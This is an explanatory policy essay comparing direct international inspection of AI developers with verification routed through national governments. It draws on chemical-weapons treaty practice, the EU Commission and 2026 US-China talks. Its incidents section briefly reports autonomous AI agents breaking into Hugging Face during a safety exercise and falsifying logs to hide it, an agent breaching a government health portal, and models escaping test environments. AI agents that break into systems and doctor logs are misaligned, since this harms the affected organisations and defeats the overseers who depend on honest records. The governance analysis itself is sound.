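# Direct international access to AI firms versus verification routed through national governments

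## Which contacts with AI firms could be direct and which could go through a government

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. Arms control treaties have relied on verification for decades, and researchers have begun to work out what it would involve for advanced AI, meaning large models that can write software, hold conversations and carry out long tasks with little supervision. If states agreed to limit how developers train or release such models, each would want some assurance that the others were complying.

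Private companies build most of these models, so an international inspectorate checking compliance with an AI agreement would need information that firms hold. With direct access, the inspectorate obtains information from a firm, or enters its premises, without a government passing on or approving each request. With state-routed verification, firms report to their own government and the inspectorate deals with that government, usually through a state-appointed office called a national authority. Both have precedents. Chemical weapons inspectors work through national authorities, while the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, can question and fine companies itself. A mixed arrangement sends some contacts through the state and leaves others direct. No international inspectorate for AI exists, so all of these arrangements are still proposals.

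### What the firms know

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by scientists who advise the UN but do not speak for it, notes that only a few companies have the computing power, resources and proprietary tools to develop the most capable models. Most of the information needed to check compliance with an agreement would therefore be in the records of those companies or of the firms that supply their chips and data centres.

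Proposals tend to begin with training runs. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains it further. Analysts measure its size in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on a chip. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a run falls under a rule. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, name unauthorised training runs as one of two violations that verification should detect, and put the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP. The size of a run comes from a simple product:

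total computation = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds of running

The firm knows all three numbers, and outsiders can estimate some of them. Satellites can detect a large data centre's cooling equipment and heat. Wasil and colleagues think analysts could approximate the computation done at a site from a reasonably accurate measurement of the electricity reaching it, but they warn that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that a power meter also cannot show what the chips were computing. Training one enormous model and answering millions of customers' questions can both draw a great deal of power.

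The other violation on Wasil and colleagues' list involves data centres, since an agreement might cap their size or restrict where states may build them. More than one firm has information about these facilities. The developer may rent its chips from a cloud company, and the brief estimates that a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. An inspectorate could check a developer's account against the cloud company's and the chipmaker's, which is harder when the developer is the only source.

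An agreement might also require safety tests before a firm trains a model further or releases it. The firm knows which tests it ran, on which version of the model, and with what results, and inspectors could check much of this. They could not tell whether a model is safe just by examining its inner workings because, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, and the techniques for such examination are inadequate for proving anything reliably to someone else.

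Incidents are perhaps the hardest thing to learn about from outside an AI firm. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America, relays a Reuters account in which nearly 700 autonomous agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during a safety exercise. The evidence was in the two companies' computer systems, and the agents had falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

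All this limits what any inspectorate could do at present, whichever route it used. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on the computations done in data centres, but think they could after five years of serious effort. They also judge that states could not jointly detect AI emergencies today, but might be able to after the same five years.

### Where the US-China dialogue stands

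The closest thing to an international arrangement between the leading AI powers is a dialogue between their governments. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that, according to a 24 September 2026 statement by China's commerce ministry, China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations. Days later, after presidents Trump and Xi met in the United States, the White House announced a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence") and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, pointed out that the announcement did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

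By November the plans had become slightly more specific. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, and that they were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings. VOA had reported that the next round would probably take place around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that month. Trump and Xi did meet there on 19 November, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks. It is unclear whether officials also held the planned round. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree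 on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

None of this gives an outside body any contact with a firm. If the warning channel works, a company will tell its own government, which will decide whether to tell the other one. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The political climate for anything more intrusive looks poor. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump restated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China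 describes the talks as inter-governmental and wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China's preference for the UN leaves room in principle for an international body, but doesn't settle whether that body could deal with Chinese companies directly.

### Six steps, each with its own route

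An inspectorate would have at least six kinds of contact with an AI firm. For each kind, states could choose whether contact is direct or goes through a national government, though discussions of verification often treat this as a single decision.

| Step | Direct form | State-routed form |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring: the firm periodically states its activities and sites | The firm files with the inspectorate | The firm files with its national authority, which compiles a national declaration |
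| Notifying a run: the firm reports that a particular training run is planned or has begun | The firm sends the start notification to the inspectorate | The national authority receives the notification, checks it and forwards it |
| Giving inspection notice: the inspectorate warns that inspectors are coming | The inspectorate tells the firm, and tells the government at the same moment or later | The inspectorate tells the government, which tells the firm |
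| Entering and examining: inspectors visit, read records and question staff | Inspectors enter under a standing right and speak to staff alone | The government admits the inspectors for each visit, and its officials accompany them |
| Reporting findings: the inspectorate sets out what it found | The firm comments on the draft, and the report then goes to all member states | The government comments on the draft before other states see it |
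| Sanctioning: someone imposes a penalty | The inspectorate fines the firm or suspends its permission to train | Member states put pressure on the government, which punishes the firm under its own law |

Choosing between direct and state-routed contact at each of six steps gives 64 possible arrangements, and many steps also have intermediate options. For example, a firm could notify the inspectorate and the national authority at the same time, or a government could have 24 hours to object to a visit, after which its silence would count as consent. Most workable designs would therefore probably fall between fully direct and fully state-routed.

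The published proposals do not always specify which route a contact would take. In the arrangement that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, developers would notify "their host government or a designated international body" before training a highly capable model, so the notification could take either route. The company renting out the chips would then verify the notification before giving the developer access. This check works whichever body receives the notification, as long as the chip company can confirm receipt.

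Wasil and colleagues are firmer about the fourth step. They describe inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, and class all three as methods that require a nation to grant access. Inspections of developers would include interviews, audits of documents and training records, and possibly code reviews. A design could therefore have every firm file directly with the inspectorate and still depend on a government's consent for inspections.

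Whistleblowing does not fit the table, because an employee who sees a violation can write to the inspectorate without asking anyone's permission. Both papers count whistleblowers among the useful sources. Wasil and colleagues add that a determined violator might physically or digitally stop staff from making contact, and suggest regular in-person interviews as a remedy. Those interviews fall under step four, where it matters a good deal who else is present.

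### Access, authority and responsibility

Arguments about the two routes often run together three separate things.

Access is the practical ability to get information from a firm or enter its premises. It requires no legal power if the firm is willing. For example, an outside auditor invited by a company to test its model has access but no legal power, and the company can end the arrangement.

Authority is the legal power to require something of the firm and to penalise a refusal. It usually belongs to the home state, the state with legal jurisdiction over the firm or its data centre. Other bodies have whatever authority states have given them, as EU members have done with the Commission. A government can have authority without much access. For example, it may have the legal right to inspect a data centre but employ nobody who could interpret the records there.

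A treaty binds the states that join it, so the state is normally responsible for a breach. If a company trains a model above an agreed limit, international law does not usually treat the company's act as the government's own. The state is in breach if it promised to prevent such runs and failed to do so. The company may also have broken domestic law, but that is between it and its home state.

The distinction matters because changing one of the three does not change the others. If an inspectorate gains direct access to a firm, the home state remains answerable for what the inspectors find, though it may have had no part in finding it. Governments therefore have a reason to want to be informed even when they have nothing to hide, and a design that gives inspectors direct access will probably have to specify when the state learns the results. Similarly, a firm that gives an inspectorate access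 has not agreed to follow its orders.

### One training run by both routes

Corvane, an invented company, plans to train a model for 100 days on 50,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second. The run would use about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Corvane's home state has joined an agreement that requires firms to give notice of any run above 10^26 FLOP and complete certain safety tests before the run starts. Corvane's run would cross that threshold after about 23 days. Its most recent declaration listed 40,000 chips at the site.

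On the state-routed path, Corvane sends its start notification to the national authority. An official checks that it is complete and forwards it to the inspectorate, whose analysts notice the 10,000 extra chips. They ask the national authority about the chips, and it asks Corvane. The answer (a new delivery) comes back the same way, so one question and its reply take four transfers. The analysts want to see for themselves, so the inspectorate notifies the government of an inspection. The government tells Corvane, arranges visas and assigns officials to accompany the team. At the site, the inspectors count chips, read the records of which jobs ran when, and interview engineers with the officials present. They work under managed access, meaning agreed limits on what they see that protect secrets but still let them answer their question. They conclude that Corvane began the run before finishing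 one required test. The government comments on the draft report before it goes to the other member states, which then ask the home state what it intends to do. The home state decides, under its own law, whether to fine Corvane or halt the run.

On the direct path, Corvane files the same notification with the inspectorate, and the national authority may receive a copy. The analysts ask Corvane about the chips and Corvane answers, which takes two transfers. Corvane receives the inspection notice, and the government learns of it at the same time. The inspectors have a standing right of entry, which the home state wrote into its law when it joined the agreement, but they still have to cross its border. They do the same counting and reading, also under managed access, and speak to the engineers without officials present. Corvane comments on the draft, and the final report goes to every member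 state, including the home state. The inspectorate then orders Corvane to stop until the test is finished. If the home state had promised that no run would begin untested, it still has to answer to the other member states.

Verification gets more complicated if Corvane rents chips abroad, because one state then has jurisdiction over the company and another over the data centre. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions renting capacity in other jurisdictions as a way to escape checks that depend on where hardware is located. On the state-routed path, the two national authorities must cooperate, and each may hold only part of the records. On the direct path, Corvane files once, but the inspectors also need a right of entry in the second country, and the data centre's owner becomes another firm with records to examine.

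A firm's records contain the same information whether international or national inspectors examine them. Wasil and colleagues think that data centre inspections could probably detect unauthorised runs only if the chips kept some form of activity log. If Corvane's chips keep none, both teams of inspectors would probably miss such runs.

### Five points in dispute

The oldest worry about going through a government is state filtering, in which the government omits, delays, alters or blocks information that would otherwise reach the inspectorate. It might do this to protect a national champion or to hide a programme of its own. People disagree about how often this happens and how easily inspectors would notice.

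Going through a government also takes time, even if the government is honest. Corvane's run crosses the threshold in its fourth week, so an answer that takes a month would arrive too late to prevent that.

One doubt about direct access to AI firms is that a regulator can have a clear right to demand documents from a company and still receive them late, incomplete or only after a lawsuit. A more basic doubt is whether an international body could force an unwilling firm to do anything without the courts and police of the firm's home state.

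Company secrets are a concern whether access is direct or goes through a government. These secrets include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training methods and customer data. A firm might fear an inspectorate that employs citizens of rival countries, or it might fear its own government's officials more. States also have secrets to protect. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts about location or computing capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information, and Triolo expects the durability of the US-China channel to depend on how the two governments protect the information they share.

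## The case for going through national authorities, as chemical inspections do

A government that joins an AI agreement is responsible to the other members for companies it does not own. The basic argument for routing verification through national governments is that a government with this responsibility should know what a firm tells the inspectorate and have a chance to act on it.

The best working example is probably the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect in 1997. It bans chemical weapons, but many ordinary industrial chemicals can also be used to make them, so it lets international inspectors into commercial plants as well as military sites. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has 193 member states. Much of their work is checking private companies that are doing legal business, and the same would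 be true of AI inspectors.

### Why keep the government in the middle

The *Chemical Weapons Convention* places nearly every duty on member states. Article VI requires each state to ensure that toxic chemicals on its territory serve only permitted purposes and to open the relevant plants to inspection. Companies owe no direct duties to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. If a plant has filed the wrong figures or exceeded a limit, a government that sees the paperwork first can correct the figures or stop the plant before rival states hear of the problem.

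Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the treaty forbids the state to do, and to back the ban with criminal penalties that also cover its citizens abroad. The OPCW explains that national laws matter so much because the inspections are intrusive and cover private companies as well as government facilities. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes the British law, which obliges companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to give the government the information it requests and to admit OPCW inspectors. The United States passed its own implementing law. The OPCW has no courts or police, but a British firm that turned inspectors away would be breaking British law, and British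 courts could deal with it.

This only works where the state has passed the law. OPCW's *National Implementation Framework* (2019) lists the minimum for a state with no chemical weapons and no plants to declare. Its law should contain:

- definitions that match the treaty's
- controls on toxic chemicals and reporting of trade in the listed ones
- a list of prohibited acts
- penalties for violations
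- application of those penalties to citizens abroad
- a legal basis for detailed regulations
- a national authority.

The OPCW wrote in the same document that more needed to be done to help states get this far, and it is still teaching regulators the basics. Indian Chemical News' *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness* describes a three-day course in Kuala Lumpur, the first in-person OPCW training on Article VI since 2022. An AI agreement would be easier to implement in one respect, because there are so few leading developers that good laws in a handful of countries would cover most of them, at least until one moved to a country without such laws.

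Firms also benefit from dealing with a single regulator that works under laws they already know. The British national authority, a small office in the energy department, collects information from about 350 organisations a year and files it with the OPCW through a secure online system. It visits many newly declared plants to explain their duties and handles the arrangements for inspections. The OPCW benefits too, because it corresponds with 193 national authorities instead of every chemical company in the world.

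An AI inspectorate could easily correspond with every leading developer itself, so it would gain less than the OPCW does from having national authorities handle the correspondence. Developers might still benefit a good deal, because they could otherwise get overlapping questions. For example, the home regulator of Corvane, the invented company in the previous section, and the inspectorate could both ask it about a "training run" but define the term differently. A national authority could settle on one definition and ask once. The advantage shrinks if Corvane rents chips abroad, because two national authorities would then be asking.

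A national authority can also improve the information it passes on. The OPCW advises national authorities to compare what a plant reports with other sources and to resolve discrepancies before filing. An AI authority could check a firm's reports against a cloud company's records or an electricity supplier's bills, which it could demand under domestic law. However, the inspectorate would have difficulty telling a government's honest corrections from dishonest ones.

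Governments may also be more willing to ratify a treaty with intrusive inspections if they keep some control over them, and the Chemical Weapons Convention gives them quite a lot. A state can reject individual inspectors in advance and comment on the findings, and in the most sensitive inspections it can take account of constitutional limits on searches and seizures. Nearly every country has joined, but this is limited evidence for the argument because many members gave up very little. According to the OPCW, a state with no chemical weapons and hardly any chemical industry can run its national authority with one or two people.

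The countries that matter most for AI would give up much more. Given Trump's hostility to "globalist regulation" and China's inter-governmental approach to the talks, both governments would probably find it easier to sign a treaty that left them in charge of contact with their own companies. Supporters of direct access could reply that a treaty can be easy to sign because it is easy to evade. Which consideration weighs more depends on how often governments misuse their role as intermediaries, and the Convention's procedure gives them several opportunities to do so.

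### Declaring activities and choosing sites

The treaty sorts chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals, and the ingredients for making them, that have limited commercial uses. Industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. A fourth category covers plants that make other organic chemicals, because a firm might be able to convert their equipment to make weapons.

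Each state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention files an initial declaration within 30 days and updates it every year. The state must declare a plant individually above one quantity of a chemical, and the plant becomes liable to inspection above a higher one. These thresholds are 1 and 10 kilograms a year for the most dangerous Schedule 2 chemicals, and 30 and 200 tonnes a year for Schedule 3 chemicals. An AI agreement could copy this with two compute thresholds, a lower one that triggers a report and a higher one that makes the firm liable to inspection.

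The national authority knows more than the OPCW does. In 2025, 253 British organisations reported amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals that were too small for individual declarations, and the OPCW received only national totals for them. Nine organisations made individual declarations for Schedule 2, none did for Schedule 3, and 66 did for other organic chemicals. If states adopted the same practice for AI, a government would know about every medium-sized training run while the inspectorate saw only a total. The inspectorate might then miss a firm that had reported one large run as several smaller ones.

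The OPCW picks the sites for routine inspections itself. For Schedule 2 plants, it weighs the risk that each one poses and must time its visits so that nobody can predict them exactly. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants, a computer program makes a random selection, weighted by geography and by what the OPCW knows about each site. The treaty also caps the number of visits. No Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or other organic chemical plant receives more than two routine inspections a year. For Schedule 3 and other organic plants together, a state can receive at most

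3 + 5% of its declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower.

A state with 100 such sites would therefore receive no more than eight visits, and the ceiling of 20 applies from 340 sites upwards.

This part of the procedure prevents a government from steering inspectors towards its best-run plants, but the OPCW draws at random only from the list the government supplies, so it will never select an undeclared plant.

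The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections a year for 2024 and 2025, 130 of them at other organic chemical plants. The usual figure before the pandemic was 241, and a return to that level was expected by 2026. Britain received five inspections in 2025, three of them at industrial sites. With only a few AI developers and their data centres to cover, an AI inspectorate could probably manage with far fewer than 200 visits a year, though each visit would need specialists who could also earn high salaries at the firms they were inspecting.

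### Notice, the visit and the report

Before an inspection, the OPCW notifies the government, which must acknowledge within an hour. The notification gives the site, the inspectors' names and their expected time of arrival. The treaty leaves it to the government to tell the company. In its guide for firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the UK National Authority promises to telephone the company as soon as it hears from the OPCW and to confirm in writing straight afterwards.

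| Type of site or inspection | Minimum notice to the state | Notice runs until inspectors reach | Longest visit without an agreed extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours (72 for a first visit) | the country's point of entry | no limit |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | the plant | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | the plant | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemical plants | 120 hours | the plant | 24 hours |
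| Challenge inspection | 12 hours | the country's point of entry | 84 hours |

Inspectors may need up to 12 hours to travel from the airport to the site, so a Schedule 1 facility could have about 36 hours' warning in practice. For the ordinary plants that make up most of the programme, the government and the company both have at least five days' warning.

When the team lands, officials check the inspectors' names and compare their equipment with an approved list. The state can object to anyone on the OPCW's roster in advance, but once notified of a visit, it cannot remove a member of that team. At the plant, company staff brief the inspectors for up to three hours. The UK National Authority advises firms to take this briefing seriously because inspectors arrive knowing little about the plant's processes, which the declarations do not describe.

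The inspectors then choose what to examine. The treaty's general rules give them "unimpeded access to the inspection site" and the right to read relevant records and ask for photographs and samples, but later provisions narrow these rights. At Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants, for example, they see records only if the state agrees that this would help. Government officials may accompany the team throughout and sit in on its interviews with staff.

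The treaty entitles inspectors to communicate directly with headquarters in The Hague, in code if they wish, for as long as they are in the country. According to the British guide, firms should provide a room that the team can lock and seal whenever it leaves, and a way to send headquarters a situation report at the end of each day. A government can delay the team or argue with it about what it may see, but it has no right to read those reports before they are sent.

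The Chemical Weapons Convention routes verification only partly through national governments. Declarations and inspection notices pass through the government, which is responsible for any violation. But employees of an international body inspect private companies' plants and report their findings to their own headquarters. People who cite chemical inspections as proof that states will accept verification only through governments tend to overlook this. States accepted this arrangement in 1997, and 193 are now subject to it.

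The inspected government can dispute the findings of a chemical inspection but cannot rewrite them. At the end of the visit, the team leader signs the preliminary findings, and the state's representative countersigns to confirm having read them. The inspectors then have ten days to prepare a final report, which goes first to the inspected state. The state can add written comments in an annex, and the report and comments must reach the OPCW's Director-General within 30 days of the inspection. Inspectors who disagree with their colleagues can attach their own observations, and the report must describe how well the state cooperated.

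If something remains unclear, the Director-General asks the state about it. If there appears to be a violation, the Director-General informs the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, which can ask the state to correct the problem by a set date. The Council can also take the matter to the full membership and, in grave and urgent cases, to the UN Security Council. All these measures are directed at the state, and only the company's own government can penalize the company.

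### Challenge inspections, which no state has requested

The Convention allows challenge inspections, in which the OPCW can go to any location in a member state, including sites the government has not declared. Only another member state can request one. The OPCW cannot start one based on its own findings, and neither can an employee who has seen something suspicious.

The requesting state sends its evidence to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time. The Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours, but only by a three-quarters majority of all its members, or 31 votes out of 41. The two states involved may not vote. This high threshold makes it hard for a state to block an inspection by calling in favours. The inspected state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border.

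Inspectors may take much longer to get inside. If the state disputes the boundary of the site, it has up to 36 hours to bring the team to a boundary it prefers, and negotiations can continue for another 72 hours. The treaty requires access within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country. Adding the 12 hours' notice makes 120 hours, the same notice that an ordinary Schedule 3 plant receives. Access to declared plants should be much quicker, since the team must reach the boundary within 24 hours and the briefing may last no more than three hours.

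The treaty limits what a state can do with the extra time. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the state must begin recording every vehicle that leaves the site, and once the inspectors reach the boundary they can watch the exits and take samples of air and soil. These precautions suit chemicals, which are bulky and leave traces. They would do much less at a data centre, where staff could delete records or send a model elsewhere over a network. Staff could also carry out a storage device in a pocket, since the inspectors may not search people leaving the site or their private cars. An AI version of the treaty would need a way to preserve computer records from the moment the state received notice.

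OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) records that no state had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. States asked for improvised missions instead, and over the past decade the OPCW has carried them out in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Britain and several other countries. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the American-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection rather than bombing Syria in April 2018.

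One explanation for the lack of requests is deterrence, since a state that expects inspectors at 12 hours' notice may not build a secret plant. Another is that requests are politically difficult, because the requesting state has to accuse another government openly and supply its evidence. If the Council decides the request was an abuse, it can consider making that state pay towards the inspection. The record fits both, but deterrence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because states have often had suspicions serious enough to send other missions.

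Some members are also not ready to receive a team. By the end of May 2025, 51 of them, about a quarter, had not designated the airports or other entry points that inspectors would use, although the treaty gives new members 30 days to do so. Members must also issue inspectors long-term visas, and 20 had either not replied about this or sent incomplete information. The OPCW warned that such gaps could seriously affect its ability to respond promptly. Because governments, not firms, left these gaps, giving inspectors more rights against firms would not close them.

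The problem could be worse for AI, because the likely targets are the most powerful states. A small country that suspected an American or Chinese developer would have to accuse the US or Chinese government, perhaps while depending on that developer's products. An AI agreement could let the head of the inspectorate order a challenge inspection and still route everything else through national governments. Member states could stop the inspection by a similar vote.

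### Who carried out inspections under earlier agreements

Other treaties have verified compliance differently from the Convention. In *Who Watches?*, a short analysis published by Uppsala University, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) counted 99 verification mechanisms, dating from 1959 to 2015, in 31 arms control agreements. In 58 of the 61 mechanisms that belonged to two-country agreements, the parties inspected each other. In agreements among several countries, states inspected each other in 53% of the mechanisms, a body created by the treaty did the work in 26%, and an outside organisation did it in 21%.

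Institutional bodies played a larger role when one party suspected another of cheating. They carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, although they accounted for only 21% of all mechanisms. That 21% is about 21 mechanisms, more than treaty-created bodies alone could supply, so the category seems to include outside organisations too. Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters most between adversaries. They recommend focusing first on two-country agreements in which governments oversee AI laboratories, while preparing for an international inspectorate.

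The finding about challenges rests on very few cases. If the team had classified two of the nine differently, the share would have dropped from 69% to 54%. Mechanisms from the same treaty also tend to resemble one another, so the 99 mechanisms are not independent choices. The analysis came from an online research sprint, and a fuller study might well classify some mechanisms differently.

Who carries out inspections is a separate question from whether access goes through governments. OPCW inspectors work for a body created by treaty, yet they send their notices through governments. Inspections of one state by another don't fit either route neatly, because they involve no international inspectorate. If the United States and China followed the usual two-country pattern, American officials would visit Chinese data centres and Chinese officials would visit American ones. The firms might well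 prefer an international team, even one that their own government had to admit.

### Certifying governments instead of firms

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues, some of whom later worked on *Verification for International AI Governance*, proposed taking the state route further than the Convention does. States would create an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions whose AI regulation met international standards. Each country would still regulate its own firms and projects. The proposal borrows from civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering, where international bodies set standards that national authorities apply.

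Trade restrictions would put pressure on countries to become certified. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell that country specialised inputs such as advanced chips. Certification could require both measures, so a country that kept trading freely with uncertified ones would risk losing its own certificate. Companies that wanted foreign customers would then have a reason to press their own governments for proper regulation. No international official would need to enter a firm's premises, which might appeal to governments that dislike the idea of foreign inspectors.

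In Corvane's case, the International AI Organization would assess whether the home state had a law requiring the test, a regulator competent to check it and a record of acting on violations. The 10,000 extra chips and the unfinished test would matter only as evidence about the regulator. This approach suits general standards better than limits on particular training runs, because a country could have a sound system and still miss one dangerous run. The proposal covers civilian AI, not governments' military projects.

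The penalty is also blunt, because withdrawing a country's certificate would punish every AI firm there, including those that had followed the rules, and its trading partners would lose access to their products. Members could probably bear the loss if the country were small, but they seem much less likely to do this to the United States, whose companies supply many of the models and chips that the other members use. Graduated measures, such as a public warning followed by restrictions on one class of product, might be more credible.

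Certification also doesn't entirely remove the need to look inside firms. An organisation that read only a country's laws and its regulator's reports would be relying on the government's account of itself. To find out whether the regulator was doing its job, the organisation's staff would have to re-examine some of the firms the regulator had cleared, including their records.

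## The case for direct powers over firms, as the European Commission has

An inspectorate with legal powers over firms would not have to rely on a government's account of those firms. The European Commission has such powers over the largest online platforms and, since August 2026, over companies that make general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for models that can do a wide range of tasks. It can write to a company without any national government's approval, set a deadline for the reply and fine the company if the reply is misleading.

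### Why go straight to the firm

When an official relays information between a firm and an inspectorate, some of it gets lost even if the official is honest and quick, because inspectors learn a lot from follow-up questions. An analyst who hears that Corvane, the invented developer, has 10,000 new chips will want to know when they arrived and which jobs ran on them, and each answer will suggest another question. An official who doesn't know why the analyst is asking may reword a question in a way that lets Corvane's engineers answer truthfully but leave out what mattered.

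The case for direct powers is stronger when the government has a stake in the firm, perhaps because it buys the firm's models for its armed forces or relies on the firm to keep the country ahead of a rival. Even without lying, its officials could decide that a discrepancy is too small to mention, or give the firm another week to find its records. Governments are already deeply involved in individual developers' affairs. *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026), a PassBlue article by former UN Development Programme official Gabriel Accascina, describes how the White House used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, then allowed about 100 American institutions to use it two weeks later. A government that decides who may use a firm's main product would struggle to relay questions about it neutrally.

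Direct access might also suit an honest government. Outsiders can't easily tell a government's honest corrections from dishonest ones, so a clean report that has passed through a government is less useful to everyone, including that government. Rivals would have more reason to believe answers that the firm gave directly to inspectors.

A single supervisor can also hold every developer to the same standard. Two national authorities might interpret the same rule differently. If one counted the computation used to generate training data and the other didn't, a firm could move to the more lenient country. A single supervisor would also see every developer's answers. If five developers reported similar electricity use for a given amount of training and a sixth reported half as much, the supervisor would have a reason to ask the sixth for its meter readings. A national authority with only one or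 two developers to watch would probably not notice the difference.

A single supervisor's mistakes would also affect every firm, and member states might suspect it of favouring one country's companies. Supporters of state-routed verification can add that if a national authority relays information poorly, another remedy is to make it independent of its government. The EU does this for Digital Services Coordinators, the national offices that supervise smaller platforms. They may not take instructions from any other public authority, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*. An AI agreement could demand the same of national authorities. That would help most in countries where courts can enforce the rule against their own government, but it would not solve the problem of lost follow-up questions.

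### Proposals for AI

Few people have actually proposed an AI inspectorate with powers like the Commission's. Two appeals from 2026 come closest, and both ask for less.

Accascina complains that the UN deals only with the effects of AI. It has no technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, no arrangement for evaluating training runs and no shared system for reporting incidents across borders. Britain and the United States test leading models through voluntary agreements with the developers, and he asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance. He suggests a small evaluation unit built from existing UN resources, such as its International Computing Centre. The UN would invite the laboratories to extend their agreements with Britain and the United States to this unit. He thinks they might accept because they would gain a credential recognised in more than two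 countries, and perhaps avoid a patchwork of national deals.

PassBlue's essay proposes that the unit deal with the laboratories directly, bypassing governments, but it proposes no legal right to do so. A laboratory could decline, or end the arrangement later, and its home government could also obstruct it. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, which carries a Reuters report, notes that the Trump administration had blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, and lifted the block only on 11 October. The London agreements that Accascina wants to extend had therefore depended on Washington's consent. A UN unit would probably be more vulnerable to such interference, because it would have no government of its own to argue its case.

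He also cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate, as a body that deals directly with the places where nuclear material is made. Its inspectors do work inside those places, but under agreements between the Agency and states. The comparison supports putting international staff inside laboratories, as the chemical weapons treaty also does, more than it supports leaving governments out.

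The other appeal is an open letter of 13 October 2026 from scientists in 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Arabic-language news site Arab48 counted 406 signatures. The letter followed several incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The signatories want developers to begin by disconnecting models capable of cyberattacks from outside networks. They also want an international body to set standards for containing such models and keep a registry of containment failures. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* reports that the registry would include every failure and eventually become public.

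According to UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*, which relays an Australian broadcaster, companies would report incidents to the body, apparently directly. Arab48 adds that reporting would be mandatory, and that the signatories want the body developed in consultation with governments. Only governments could write such a duty into the law that binds a company in California or Hangzhou, so the scientists are asking for a direct reporting line that governments set up. The press accounts mention independent oversight, but no right for the body to enter a firm's premises or to fine it.

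Toby Walsh, one of the signatories, compared the proposal to air accident investigation, which lets the whole industry learn from one crash. The comparison suits the registry but is awkward for direct access, because under international aviation rules the state where an accident happens normally investigates it and then shares the findings. Walsh told the Australian broadcaster that cooperation on reporting need not mean one set of regulations for every country.

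Yann LeCun, another leading researcher, did not sign. He regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures, not as evidence of existential danger. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, from the technology site Lowyat.NET, quotes them describing some of the breaches as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". LeCun's view is not an argument against an accident registry, because a registry helps other companies avoid preventable engineering failures.

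Most other proposals leave more to governments. A letter reproduced in PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023) asked for a compliance commission with a role similar to the IAEA's. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a body that would ensure that states adopt measures such as model registration and "tripwires" (warning signs agreed in advance). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has discussed a "technology stability board" with other G7 governments. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants the US government to help launch a standards body.

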